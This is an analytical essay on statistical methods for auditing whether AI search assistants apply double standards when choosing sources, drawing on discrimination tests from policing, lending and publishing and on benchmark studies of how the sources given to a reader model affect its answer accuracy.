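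Infra-marginality may affect a study of political bias at law reviews. Chilton, Masur and Rozema (2020), in *Political Ideology and the Law Review Selection Process*, found that law reviews with more conservative editors accepted a higher share of articles by conservative authors. If editors were favouring their own side, those articles should have received fewer citations, but ABA Journal's *Does ideology influence editors' law review picks?* reports that they received more. Chilton and colleagues concluded that editors are better at judging articles by authors who share their politics.

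That's plausible, but it doesn't rule out favouritism. An editor who can easily tell good articles from bad ones when the authors share her views will accept better articles from them on average, even if her bar for them is slightly lower. Similarly, an assistant might be better at spotting weak pages on one side, for instance because its training data contained more criticism of such pages.

### When a double standard goes unseen

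Infra-marginality can also hide real bias, as Pierson (2020), in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*, notes about comparing the share of positive tests in different racial groups. In this second invented set of pages, the assistant has a higher bar for favourable pages:

| | Pages available | Bar | Pages cited | Average reliability of cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
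| Favourable | 20 at 0.8 and 20 at 0.7 | 0.75 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Unfavourable | 20 at 0.95 and 20 at 0.65 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.8 |

The averages are equal, so the outcome test shows no bias. But the assistant skipped favourable pages whose reliability was 0.7 while citing unfavourable pages whose reliability was only 0.65.

The benchmark test would show a difference in this case, because the assistant cited half of the favourable pages and all of the unfavourable ones. But suppose the search had also returned 40 unfavourable pages with a reliability of 0.3, and the assistant had skipped them. It would then have cited half of the pages on each side, and neither test would show anything wrong.

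### A model in which the average equals the bar

Knowles, Persico and Todd tried to solve the problem in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001) with a model of how police and drivers respond to each other. Suppose drivers in one group carry drugs more often. Police who want to make arrests will search that group more, which makes carrying drugs riskier, so fewer of its members do it. This continues until a search is equally likely to succeed whichever kind of driver the police choose. The average success rate then equals the bar, so the outcome test works. Police in Maryland searched Black drivers much more often than white drivers, but Knowles and colleagues found the data consistent with no racial prejudice.

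The model assumes that drivers know how likely the police are to search them, which critics cited by Simoiu and colleagues consider a strong assumption. The equivalent assumption for web pages would be even stronger, because publishers would have to know how good a page must be for the assistant to cite it, and adjust their pages until all the cited ones only just qualified. Some websites try to meet an assistant's standards, but a shop can't quickly replace a testimonial with a good trial, and researchers don't run a worse trial because an assistant would still cite it.

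### Comparing pages near the bar

A more direct solution is to compare only the cases that barely qualified. Researchers sometimes find these by comparing strict and lenient decision makers. Suppose one police officer searches 2% of drivers and finds contraband in 30% of the searches, while another searches 4% of similar drivers with the same success rate. The second officer's extra searches must also succeed 30% of the time, so the average success rate is a good guide to the rate for borderline searches.

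*Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency* (2020) reports this pattern among highway patrol troopers in Texas, where those who searched more often were no less successful at finding contraband. Searches of Black and Hispanic drivers were no more likely to find contraband than searches of white drivers. The paper concludes that troopers could search each group equally often, make the same total number of searches, and find more contraband.

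An auditor can look for marginal pages by asking an assistant for five sources and then for ten, since the pages it adds should be closer to its bar. If the assistant worked down from the best page, the auditor would reach the right conclusion in both examples. The last pages added would have a reliability of 0.65 on both sides in the one-bar example, and 0.8 on the favourable side and 0.65 on the unfavourable side in the two-bar example.

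This works only if the assistant adds pages roughly in order of quality. Asking for more sources may also make it run a new search. She could instead repeat the question many times and study the pages it cites in only some runs. Some of those pages will be near the bar, but others will be missing from some runs because the search results changed.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the bar for each racial group. Their threshold test assumes that an officer estimates the probability that a driver has contraband, then searches if that probability is above the bar for the driver's group. Each group's probabilities follow a curve with its own centre and spread. The part of the curve above the bar determines both the search rate and the success rate. The test uses those two rates to estimate the curve and the bar.

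A group's search rate and success rate can't determine three unknowns (the centre and spread of the group's probabilities, and the bar). Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary groups. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and the searches succeed 39% of the time for red drivers and 44% for blue drivers. These figures could reflect discrimination against red drivers, with bars of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. They could also reflect discrimination against blue drivers, with bars of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, if the blue group's probabilities were more spread out.

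To narrow down the answer, the team assumed that differences between the groups' curves follow the same pattern in every police department. With four groups and 100 departments, the model then has 606 main unknowns and 800 observed rates. It also uses priors, which are assumptions about how likely different values are before seeing the data. The priors matter most where a department stopped few drivers from a group.

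The team applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

A low bar is bad for drivers because officers need less evidence to search them. The outcome test suggests that Asian drivers face more discrimination than Black drivers, but the estimated bar for Asian drivers is close to that for white drivers.

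In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers. They found contraband on 16% of the Black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers. The outcome test would therefore suggest bias against white drivers, but the threshold test estimated the bar for a search at 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. The results differ because the threshold test relies on a curve that nobody can observe. Simoiu and colleagues have some support for the curve's shape, since stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband.

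They also ran the test with days of the week and seasons in place of race and found little difference in the bars, as expected. Broader priors didn't change the main results. However, Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. Sharad Goel co-wrote both papers, so he is criticizing his own earlier work.

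*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) made the test about a hundred times faster, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. The assumption about departments is a bigger problem for source audits. If topics took the place of departments, the difference in quality between favourable and unfavourable pages would have to be similar for every topic. That might be reasonable for a set of similar supplements, but it's unlikely for a mixture of supplements and vaccines, where the weak pages tend to lean opposite ways.

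### Requiring both tests to agree

The robust outcome test from Gaebler and Goel combines the two simple tests. It indicates a higher bar for a group only if the decision maker selects its members less often *and* the selected members turn out better.

For sources, let r be a page's reliability as far as the assistant can judge it, and let U(r) be the share of pages with that reliability that are unfavourable. Apart from sampling error, the test is guaranteed to be right if the assistant cites the pages on each side that reach that side's bar and U(r) is monotonic, meaning it never rises in one place and falls in another as r increases.

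When U(r) is monotonic, one side has better pages overall, and its pages above any given bar are also better on average. Suppose the assistant cites favourable pages less often, and the ones it cites are more reliable. If favourable pages are better overall, only a higher bar for them can explain the lower citation rate. If they are worse, only a higher bar can explain the greater reliability of those cited. The auditor can therefore conclude that favourable pages face a higher bar without knowing which side has better pages.

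In the one-bar example, the assistant cites favourable pages less often, but they are also less reliable. The two tests disagree, so the robust test is inconclusive, which is a reasonable result for an assistant with no double standard. But the guarantee doesn't apply:

| Reliability | Unfavourable pages | All pages | Unfavourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
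| 0.95 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |

The unfavourable share falls and then rises, so a small change to the example can make the test fail. Suppose 50 of the 100 favourable pages, rather than 20, had a reliability of 0.65. With the same bar of 0.6, the assistant would cite 50% of the favourable pages and 40% of the unfavourable ones. The cited unfavourable pages would still be more reliable, so the robust test would wrongly indicate a higher bar for unfavourable pages.

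In practice, the condition may fail only slightly. Gaebler and Goel checked it with data on loans, bail decisions, police stops and law school admissions, and it held approximately in all four. In simulations based on those data, the robust test was nearly always right when its result was conclusive. They then applied it to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies were biased against white people relative to Black people. The robust test found bias against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest.

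The robust test is less useful when one group is much better than the other, because the better group will tend to have both the higher selection rate and the better outcomes unless the double standard is severe. Supplement pages could easily differ this much in quality. The test would also miss the double standard in the two-bar example, where the cited pages on both sides are equally reliable.

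Hengel, Moon and Tol (2024), in *Gender and equality in economics and finance journals*, use the spread of outcomes as well as the average. They assume that the quality of each group's submissions is normally distributed. Under that assumption, a group faces a higher bar if journals accept the same share of both groups' papers and that group's accepted papers are better on average but no more varied. Among almost 130,000 submissions to 32 journals, accepted papers by women got about 7% more citations than those by men, with less variation, and journals accepted women's papers at similar or lower rates.

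An auditor who applied these conditions wouldn't raise a false alarm in the one-bar example, because the cited unfavourable pages vary more than the favourable ones. But page quality may be far from normally distributed if the web contains a few good trials and many shop pages.

### Grading the pages the assistant skipped

Banks usually don't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and police don't learn what was in the cars they didn't search. This missing information causes most of the difficulties with these tests. An auditor can get much of the equivalent information about an AI assistant by grading the pages in her baseline that the assistant skipped.

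In *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?*, Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2018) collected citation counts for nearly 30,000 submissions to four economics journals, including those the journals rejected. They corrected for the extra citations that come from being published and found that papers by women got about 25% more citations than papers by men with similar referee ratings and publication records. This suggests that referees set a higher bar for women.

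A simple benchmark test would have missed it, because men and women were about equally likely to be invited to revise their papers when the team did not control for authors' publication records. Card and colleagues also point out that, without any outright discrimination, referees might undervalue some feature that is more common in papers by women, such as a particular balance between methods and substance. An assistant could likewise undervalue a type of study that happens to be more common on one side.

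The auditor can estimate an assistant's bars by grouping the pages on each side by reliability and calculating what share of each group the assistant cited. In the two-bar example, the assistant cited the favourable pages at 0.8 and skipped those at 0.7, so its bar for favourable pages is between the two. It cited unfavourable pages at 0.65, so its bar for those can't be higher than that. The auditor can see the double standard without assuming the shape of a curve.

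In the one-bar example, the assistant cited the pages at 0.65 and skipped those at 0.3 on both sides. She would find no sign of a double standard, although the two sides' bars could still differ between 0.3 and 0.65, where there are no pages to test them.

Real assistants won't have such sharp cut-offs. A more realistic model is a curve that Gaebler and Goel use for imperfectly consistent decision makers:

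P(cited) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(r − t)))

Here t is the reliability at which the assistant cites a page half the time, and λ is how sharply its decisions change around that point. The auditor can estimate t for each side, and the difference between the two measures the double standard. In the journal version of *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (2025), Gaebler and Goel say that more direct methods may be better than their test when researchers can estimate risk accurately.

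An assistant that cites only ten pages will also skip many good ones for lack of room or because it has already cited a page about the same trial. The auditor should therefore count duplicate pages once, then compare how often the assistant cites equally reliable pages on each side. If the difference between 33% and 47% in the supplement example were real, she would need about 200 passing pages on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting it. She would probably need more, because citing one page leaves less room for others in the same answer.

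Grading skipped pages can also reveal unequal treatment that the outcome test may miss. Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, which means setting different bars, from statistical discrimination, which means using group membership as a clue to an individual's quality. An assistant that can't check a trial might mark down a favourable page because most favourable pages are unreliable. If its estimates were right on average, it could have the same bar for both sides and still cite good favourable pages less often than equally reliable unfavourable ones. The auditor would see this difference, but she couldn't tell from it alone which kind of discrimination was responsible.

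### Measuring reliability independently

The auditor can't measure reliability with the same quality score that is in dispute. In the two-bar example, suppose her score rates every favourable page 0.15 too low. The favourable pages at 0.8 and 0.7 would then score 0.65 and 0.55. A single bar of 0.6 would explain all of the assistant's choices, so her results wouldn't show the double standard.

She needs evidence that doesn't depend on the score, but each of the obvious measures has its own problem:

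| Measure | Problem |
|---|---|
| Corrections | Careful publishers correct more of their mistakes |
| Retractions | They are rare and can take years |
| Replications | Most studies don't have one, and the result also bears on the disputed question |
| Fact-checks | Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine |

Unequal scrutiny alone can produce a false result. Suppose 20% of the claims on each side are wrong, but critics find 80% of the errors on favourable pages and only half of those on unfavourable pages. The measured error rates would be 16% and 10%, so the outcome test would suggest that the assistant had a lower bar for favourable pages.

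Checking a random sample of claims from every page avoids most of these problems. The checkers shouldn't know which pages the assistant cited, and they should leave out the disputed conclusion. They can check whether a trial exists, how many people took part, and whether the page reports its results correctly. The auditor still has to judge the trial's quality separately.

### Use in audits of AI citations

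The large audits of AI citations by Zhang, Grossman, Chen, Jin and their colleagues mostly compared what assistants cite with what search engines return, which is closer to a benchmark test. They did not use outcome tests or estimate a separate bar for each side of a question. Gaebler and Goel mention uses of the outcome test in lending, hiring, publishing, elections and criminal justice, but not in AI search, where it may well be untried.

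SourceBench already has some of the necessary data, since Jin and colleagues graded pages from both the assistants and Google, including pages for debate questions. Researchers would still have to label each page's stance and identify which of Google's pages each assistant skipped. They would also need a measure of reliability that, unlike SourceBench's accuracy grade, doesn't reward agreement with the consensus.

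## Checking source selection by the accuracy of the answers

The pages an assistant cites can all be accurate and still mislead as a set, for instance by leaving out the best trial on one side. Checking the reliability of each page won't reveal this, so an auditor can instead give the whole set to a reader who doesn't know the answers. If the assistant selects well, this reader should get more questions right than a reader who has only the search results.

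### Changing the sources and keeping the reader

The reader can be a language model or a group of people. The test has six steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and drop those that the reader or the assistant can answer from memory.
2. Ask the assistant each question and save the pages it cites, but not its answer.
3. Run the independent search on the same day and save the results.
4. Count copies once in both sets.
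5. Give the reader each question four times: with the assistant's sources, with the top baseline results, with pages drawn from the baseline according to their quality weights, and with no sources. Keep the number of pages and the amount of text the same wherever there are sources, and shuffle the pages.
6. Compare the numbers of correct answers.

The assistant's memory matters as much as the reader's, because if the assistant already knew the answer and picked pages to fit it, those pages would also lead the reader to the right answer.

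Many standard questions fail the memory check because models can answer them without sources. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol answered 89.7% of one set of questions correctly without any sources and 94.6% when it could search, so better sources could add little. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) excluded every question that GPT-5 got right without tools in at least two of four tries. This works when the answer is a name or number, but a model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would be right at least twice in four tries 69% of the time. For yes-or-no questions, the auditor could ask each one ten times, half of them in reverse ("Is it useless?"), and drop those on which the model almost never contradicts itself.

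Matching the amount of text also matters, because a search service that returns more text is more likely to include the evidence, whether or not it selects sources better. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) compared three commercial search services. The typical question came with 7,810 tokens (words or parts of words) of search results from Brave and 2,704 from Firecrawl. Brave's results contained the evidence for more questions, but that may be partly because they were much longer.

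The auditor should give the reader the text of the pages directly, because a model with search tools may not open them. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), seven model set-ups got identical search results, and the share of questions they answered without opening any page ranged from 2.6% to 76%. The auditor must also remove copies, because repetition affects which sources models favor. *Whose Facts Win?* found that 13 models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

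### A worked case

Suppose the auditor has 400 yes-or-no health questions, and a reader model gets 82% of them right with the assistant's sources and 74% with the baseline's.

| | Right with the baseline's sources | Wrong with the baseline's sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the assistant's sources | 272 | 56 | 328 |
| Wrong with the assistant's sources | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Total | 296 | 104 | 400 |

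On 320 questions, the change of sources made no difference. McNemar's test uses only the other 80. If the two sets of sources were equally good, those 80 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With b questions right only with the assistant's sources and c right only with the baseline's, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (56 − 24)² / (56 + 24) = 12.8

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 3,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point advantage is roughly 4 to 12 points.

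If the auditor ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate groups of 400 questions, the statistic would be only 7.5. Pairing helps because some questions are hard with any sources, and comparing each question with itself removes this variation in difficulty. But the test assumes the questions are independent. If 30 of the 80 are about the same vitamin and depend on the same few pages, she has less evidence than the calculation suggests.

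The other two conditions help explain the advantage. Suppose the reader gets 81% right with the quality-weighted baseline and 51% with no sources, about what guessing would give. The assistant's sources are then clearly better than ordinary search results and about as good as pages chosen by the auditor's own criteria. If the reader got 90% right with the quality-weighted baseline, the assistant's sources would still be better than ordinary search results, but the assistant's users would be missing a lot of good evidence.

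### Experiments with a fixed collection of pages

Researchers have run similar experiments, mostly to compare search tools. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025; not either Chen mentioned earlier) pairs 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the collection contained the evidence for every answer. The team also added pages that looked relevant but weren't. They then tested each model with two search tools in turn, the keyword formula BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches pages by meaning.

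| Model | Correct with keyword search | Correct with search by meaning | Correct when given all the evidence pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

Changing only the search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points. This comparison reflects more than the change of sources, because each model wrote its own queries and decided when to stop, and GPT-5 averaged more than 20 searches per question. The last column is closer to the auditor's test. GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question once it had the right pages, although it had seemed a poor reader before.

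Chen and colleagues collected their pages around the questions, which real search engines can't do. Later benchmarks use collections that exist independently of the questions. *CORE* (2026) tests a search method on three benchmarks, one of which has 232 questions and about 6 million Wikipedia articles. CMASS has 423 questions and 553 million documents from a collection assembled to train language models. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 34 of the questions when it had to search, but it answered 32 of those correctly when Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave it the relevant documents.

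None of these benchmarks can be used to audit an assistant that searches the live web, because many of the pages it cites won't be in the collection. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved live search results instead. They took 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and searched for them on four search services every two days while the outcomes were still unknown, recording the results. Later, the model Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated the probability of each event from each service's saved results.

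Each forecast's Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Gemini's final forecasts averaged between 0.212 and 0.218 with results from Tavily, Exa or Parallel, and 0.255 with Google's results, which came through a service called Serper. The best and worst services differed by 0.043, while the best and worst of four models reading Tavily's results differed by 0.027.

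SourceBench graded Tavily's pages slightly below Google's, so a page rubric and an accuracy test can rank sources differently. The forecasting result isn't conclusive, though, because the services also presented their results differently, and Tavily supplies page content chosen for the query.

### How many questions the test needs

On most questions, the accuracy of the answers doesn't show which of two sets of sources is better. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compared filtered web search with an archive on 233 questions and eight models. Web search did consistently better on 16 questions and the archive on eight, while the other 209 showed no consistent difference.

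A small test can therefore easily miss a real difference. In the comparison by Selvam and Ghosh, GPT-5.4 answered 25 of 100 hard questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. The 95% interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily ran from nine fewer correct answers to nine more, so the test could have missed an 8-point advantage like the one in the worked case. The evidence differed more than the scores. Before the model opened any page, the results it had seen from Brave contained enough information to answer 30 of the questions, compared with 16 for each of the others.

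### One misleading page

A single bad source can strongly affect a reader's accuracy. Shah and Ozgur created four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some reliable and some not. Because the people and events were invented, no model could answer from memory. They asked six models 587 questions, first with ordinary search results and then with one false article added at the top of the first search.

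With a false article in the search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The true articles were still available and the models could search as often as they liked, but GPT-5 used its tools only slightly more (6.6 times per question, up from 6.5). People using the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and came from one world, but the result shows that a careful reader could answer the questions.

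A reader model that is easily misled by one page can give a good set of sources a low score, while another might ignore that page and give the set a high score. An auditor should therefore use several reader models, preferably from different companies, and report each one's results. If the assistant's sources have an advantage only when the reader model comes from the same company as the assistant, the two models may simply favor the same kinds of sources.

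An auditor can also choose a reader model by testing how well it handles bad sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gives a model a single untrustworthy document, such as fan fiction, and asks a factual question that the document answers. The model should decline to answer. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes a harder test that adds three unreliable documents, all supporting the same wrong answer. In one version, reliable documents get a credibility score of 10 and the unreliable ones get 1. In the other, a language model assigns the scores. The auditor could use the same two versions to see how much accuracy her quality-weighted baseline loses when the ratings are wrong.

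### Tests with people

People remember questions, so one person can't give four independent answers to the same question using different sources. The auditor has to assign people to conditions at random and compare the groups, which takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 74% and 82%, she would need about 420 independent answers for each set of sources. The no-sources condition is easy to include. In *Consulting Dr. Google*, for example, some participants answered questions about mental health from their own knowledge, while others searched the internet first.

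Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions and took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews. One group used ordinary search results. A second group also saw an AI overview, which the researchers had prompted to give the wrong answer. A third group had the same overview and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources.

| Condition | Correct answers |
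|---|---|
| Search results only | 65.9% |
| With the wrong AI overview | 43.2% |
| With the wrong overview and the coaching chatbot | 52.2% |

The wrong overview clearly did harm. The third group's result wasn't reliably different from the first group's, but the study had 81 to 92 people per group, so it could detect only large effects.

Accuracy depended even more on the question. Across all three groups, 89.4% correctly said that melatonin helps with jet lag, but only 41.7% correctly said that antioxidants don't help with female infertility, and 32.6% correctly said that traction doesn't help with low back pain. Among the ordinary search results, snippets that supported only "yes" were about twice as common as snippets that supported only "no" (40% and 19%). People also preferred the "yes" snippets, which got 56% of first clicks across all three groups, compared with 1.8% for "no" snippets.

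These experiments mostly test answers and sources together. Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) compared Microsoft's Copilot with Google among 97 adults in Queensland, but any difference between the products could come from the wording of Copilot's answers rather than its sources. To test the sources alone, the auditor has to show people only the source pages, without the assistant's answer. She also shouldn't ask people whether the sources helped. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) found that people's confidence in a health answer often rose as they searched, whether or not the answer was right.

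### When a one-sided selection happens to be right

An assistant that always cites sources against the popular answer will do well on questions where the popular answer is wrong. If an auditor's test questions are mostly about myths, she will reward the assistant for this habit.

Suppose the popular answer is right for half of the 400 questions in the worked case and wrong for the other half. The table shows two assistants, either of which could have produced the overall result. "Gained" means the reader was right only with the assistant's sources, and "lost" means it was right only with the baseline's.

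| | Popular answer right (200 questions) | Popular answer wrong (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20 gained, 8 lost | 36 gained, 16 lost |
| Assistant B | 2 gained, 22 lost | 54 gained, 2 lost |

Each assistant changes 56 answers from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, so McNemar's statistic is 12.8 for both. But when the popular answer is right, A raises accuracy by 6 points and B lowers it by 10. When the popular answer is wrong, A raises accuracy by 10 points and B raises it by 26. B is probably biased against popular answers.

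The mix of questions can determine whether B does better or worse than the baseline. If the popular answer were wrong on 300 questions and right on 100, B would beat the baseline by 17 points. If those proportions were swapped, B would fall 1 point below it. A's advantage would only drop from 9 points to 7.

The auditor should therefore include plenty of both kinds and report them separately. On political topics, she should also balance questions whose answers are unwelcome on the left with ones whose answers are unwelcome on the right. She might ask, for example, whether human activity is warming the planet, and whether nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity. An assistant slanted towards one party would answer one group of questions more accurately than the other.

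A balanced set also exposes some poor sources that happen to give right answers. For example, a reader who relied on shop pages would be right about melatonin but do no better than chance over the whole set.

Balance doesn't rule out every lucky answer. On one group of questions in CMASS, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 90.1% of the time, although the pages it found supported only 75.7% of the facts needed to establish the answers. The auditor should check whether the pages justify the answers in a sample of correct ones.

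### Where the answer key comes from

If a test takes its correct answers from Cochrane reviews, an assistant that tends to cite Cochrane will score well almost automatically. The test can't detect errors in the reviews, so it would reward an assistant that repeated an error and penalise one that cited better evidence.

Using several authorities helps a little. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, three physicians set the right course of action for each medical scenario, and four others, who hadn't seen the scenarios before, listed the relevant illnesses. But doctors read many of the same guidelines, so a second panel may repeat the first panel's mistakes.

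Future events are a better answer key because no authority decides them. ForecastGym took its correct answers from later events. But the auditor has to save the sources before the outcome is known. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches afterwards, even with filters for older pages, the results from one service practically revealed the outcome of 92% of the questions.

However, prediction markets cover different subjects. Sports results made up more than half of the ForecastGym data, and choosing good sources about a football match may have little to do with choosing them about a supplement. An auditor interested in health could find large trials that haven't reported yet and ask the assistant whether each will find a benefit. Waiting for the results would take years, and a trial can be wrong too, but its result won't depend on which websites the assistant prefers.

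### From checkable questions to disputed ones

The most serious objection to this test is that it has to leave out questions without an agreed answer, which are mainly the ones where people worry about slant. An assistant could choose excellent sources about jet lag and one-sided sources about the minimum wage. A company might have tuned it that way, since accuracy on factual questions is easy to measure and advertise.

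Questions with checkable answers also tend to have clearer evidence. If ten good trials agree, an assistant using almost any sensible rule for choosing sources will find some of them. When good studies conflict, the assistant has to decide how many to cite from each side, and being good at avoiding shop pages doesn't help it decide.

The auditor can make her test more relevant to open questions by choosing questions that were in dispute when the assistant answered and that later evidence settled. She can also sort them by how much informed people disagreed at the time. Suppose the advantage of the assistant's sources is 12 points on the least disputed third, 9 on the middle third and 3 on the most disputed. That decline is a good reason not to assume that the advantage extends to questions that are still open. If the advantage stayed near 8 points throughout, good selection on open questions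 would be more likely. She would still be extrapolating, because disputes that get settled may differ from those that don't, perhaps because clearer evidence was always going to emerge.

I think this test exposes bad selection much better than it proves good selection. If readers answer less accurately with an assistant's sources than with ordinary search results, it is hard to argue that the assistant chose those sources with better judgment. A high score is good evidence of sound selection on similar factual questions, but not on questions that depend partly on values, such as whether to raise the minimum wage.
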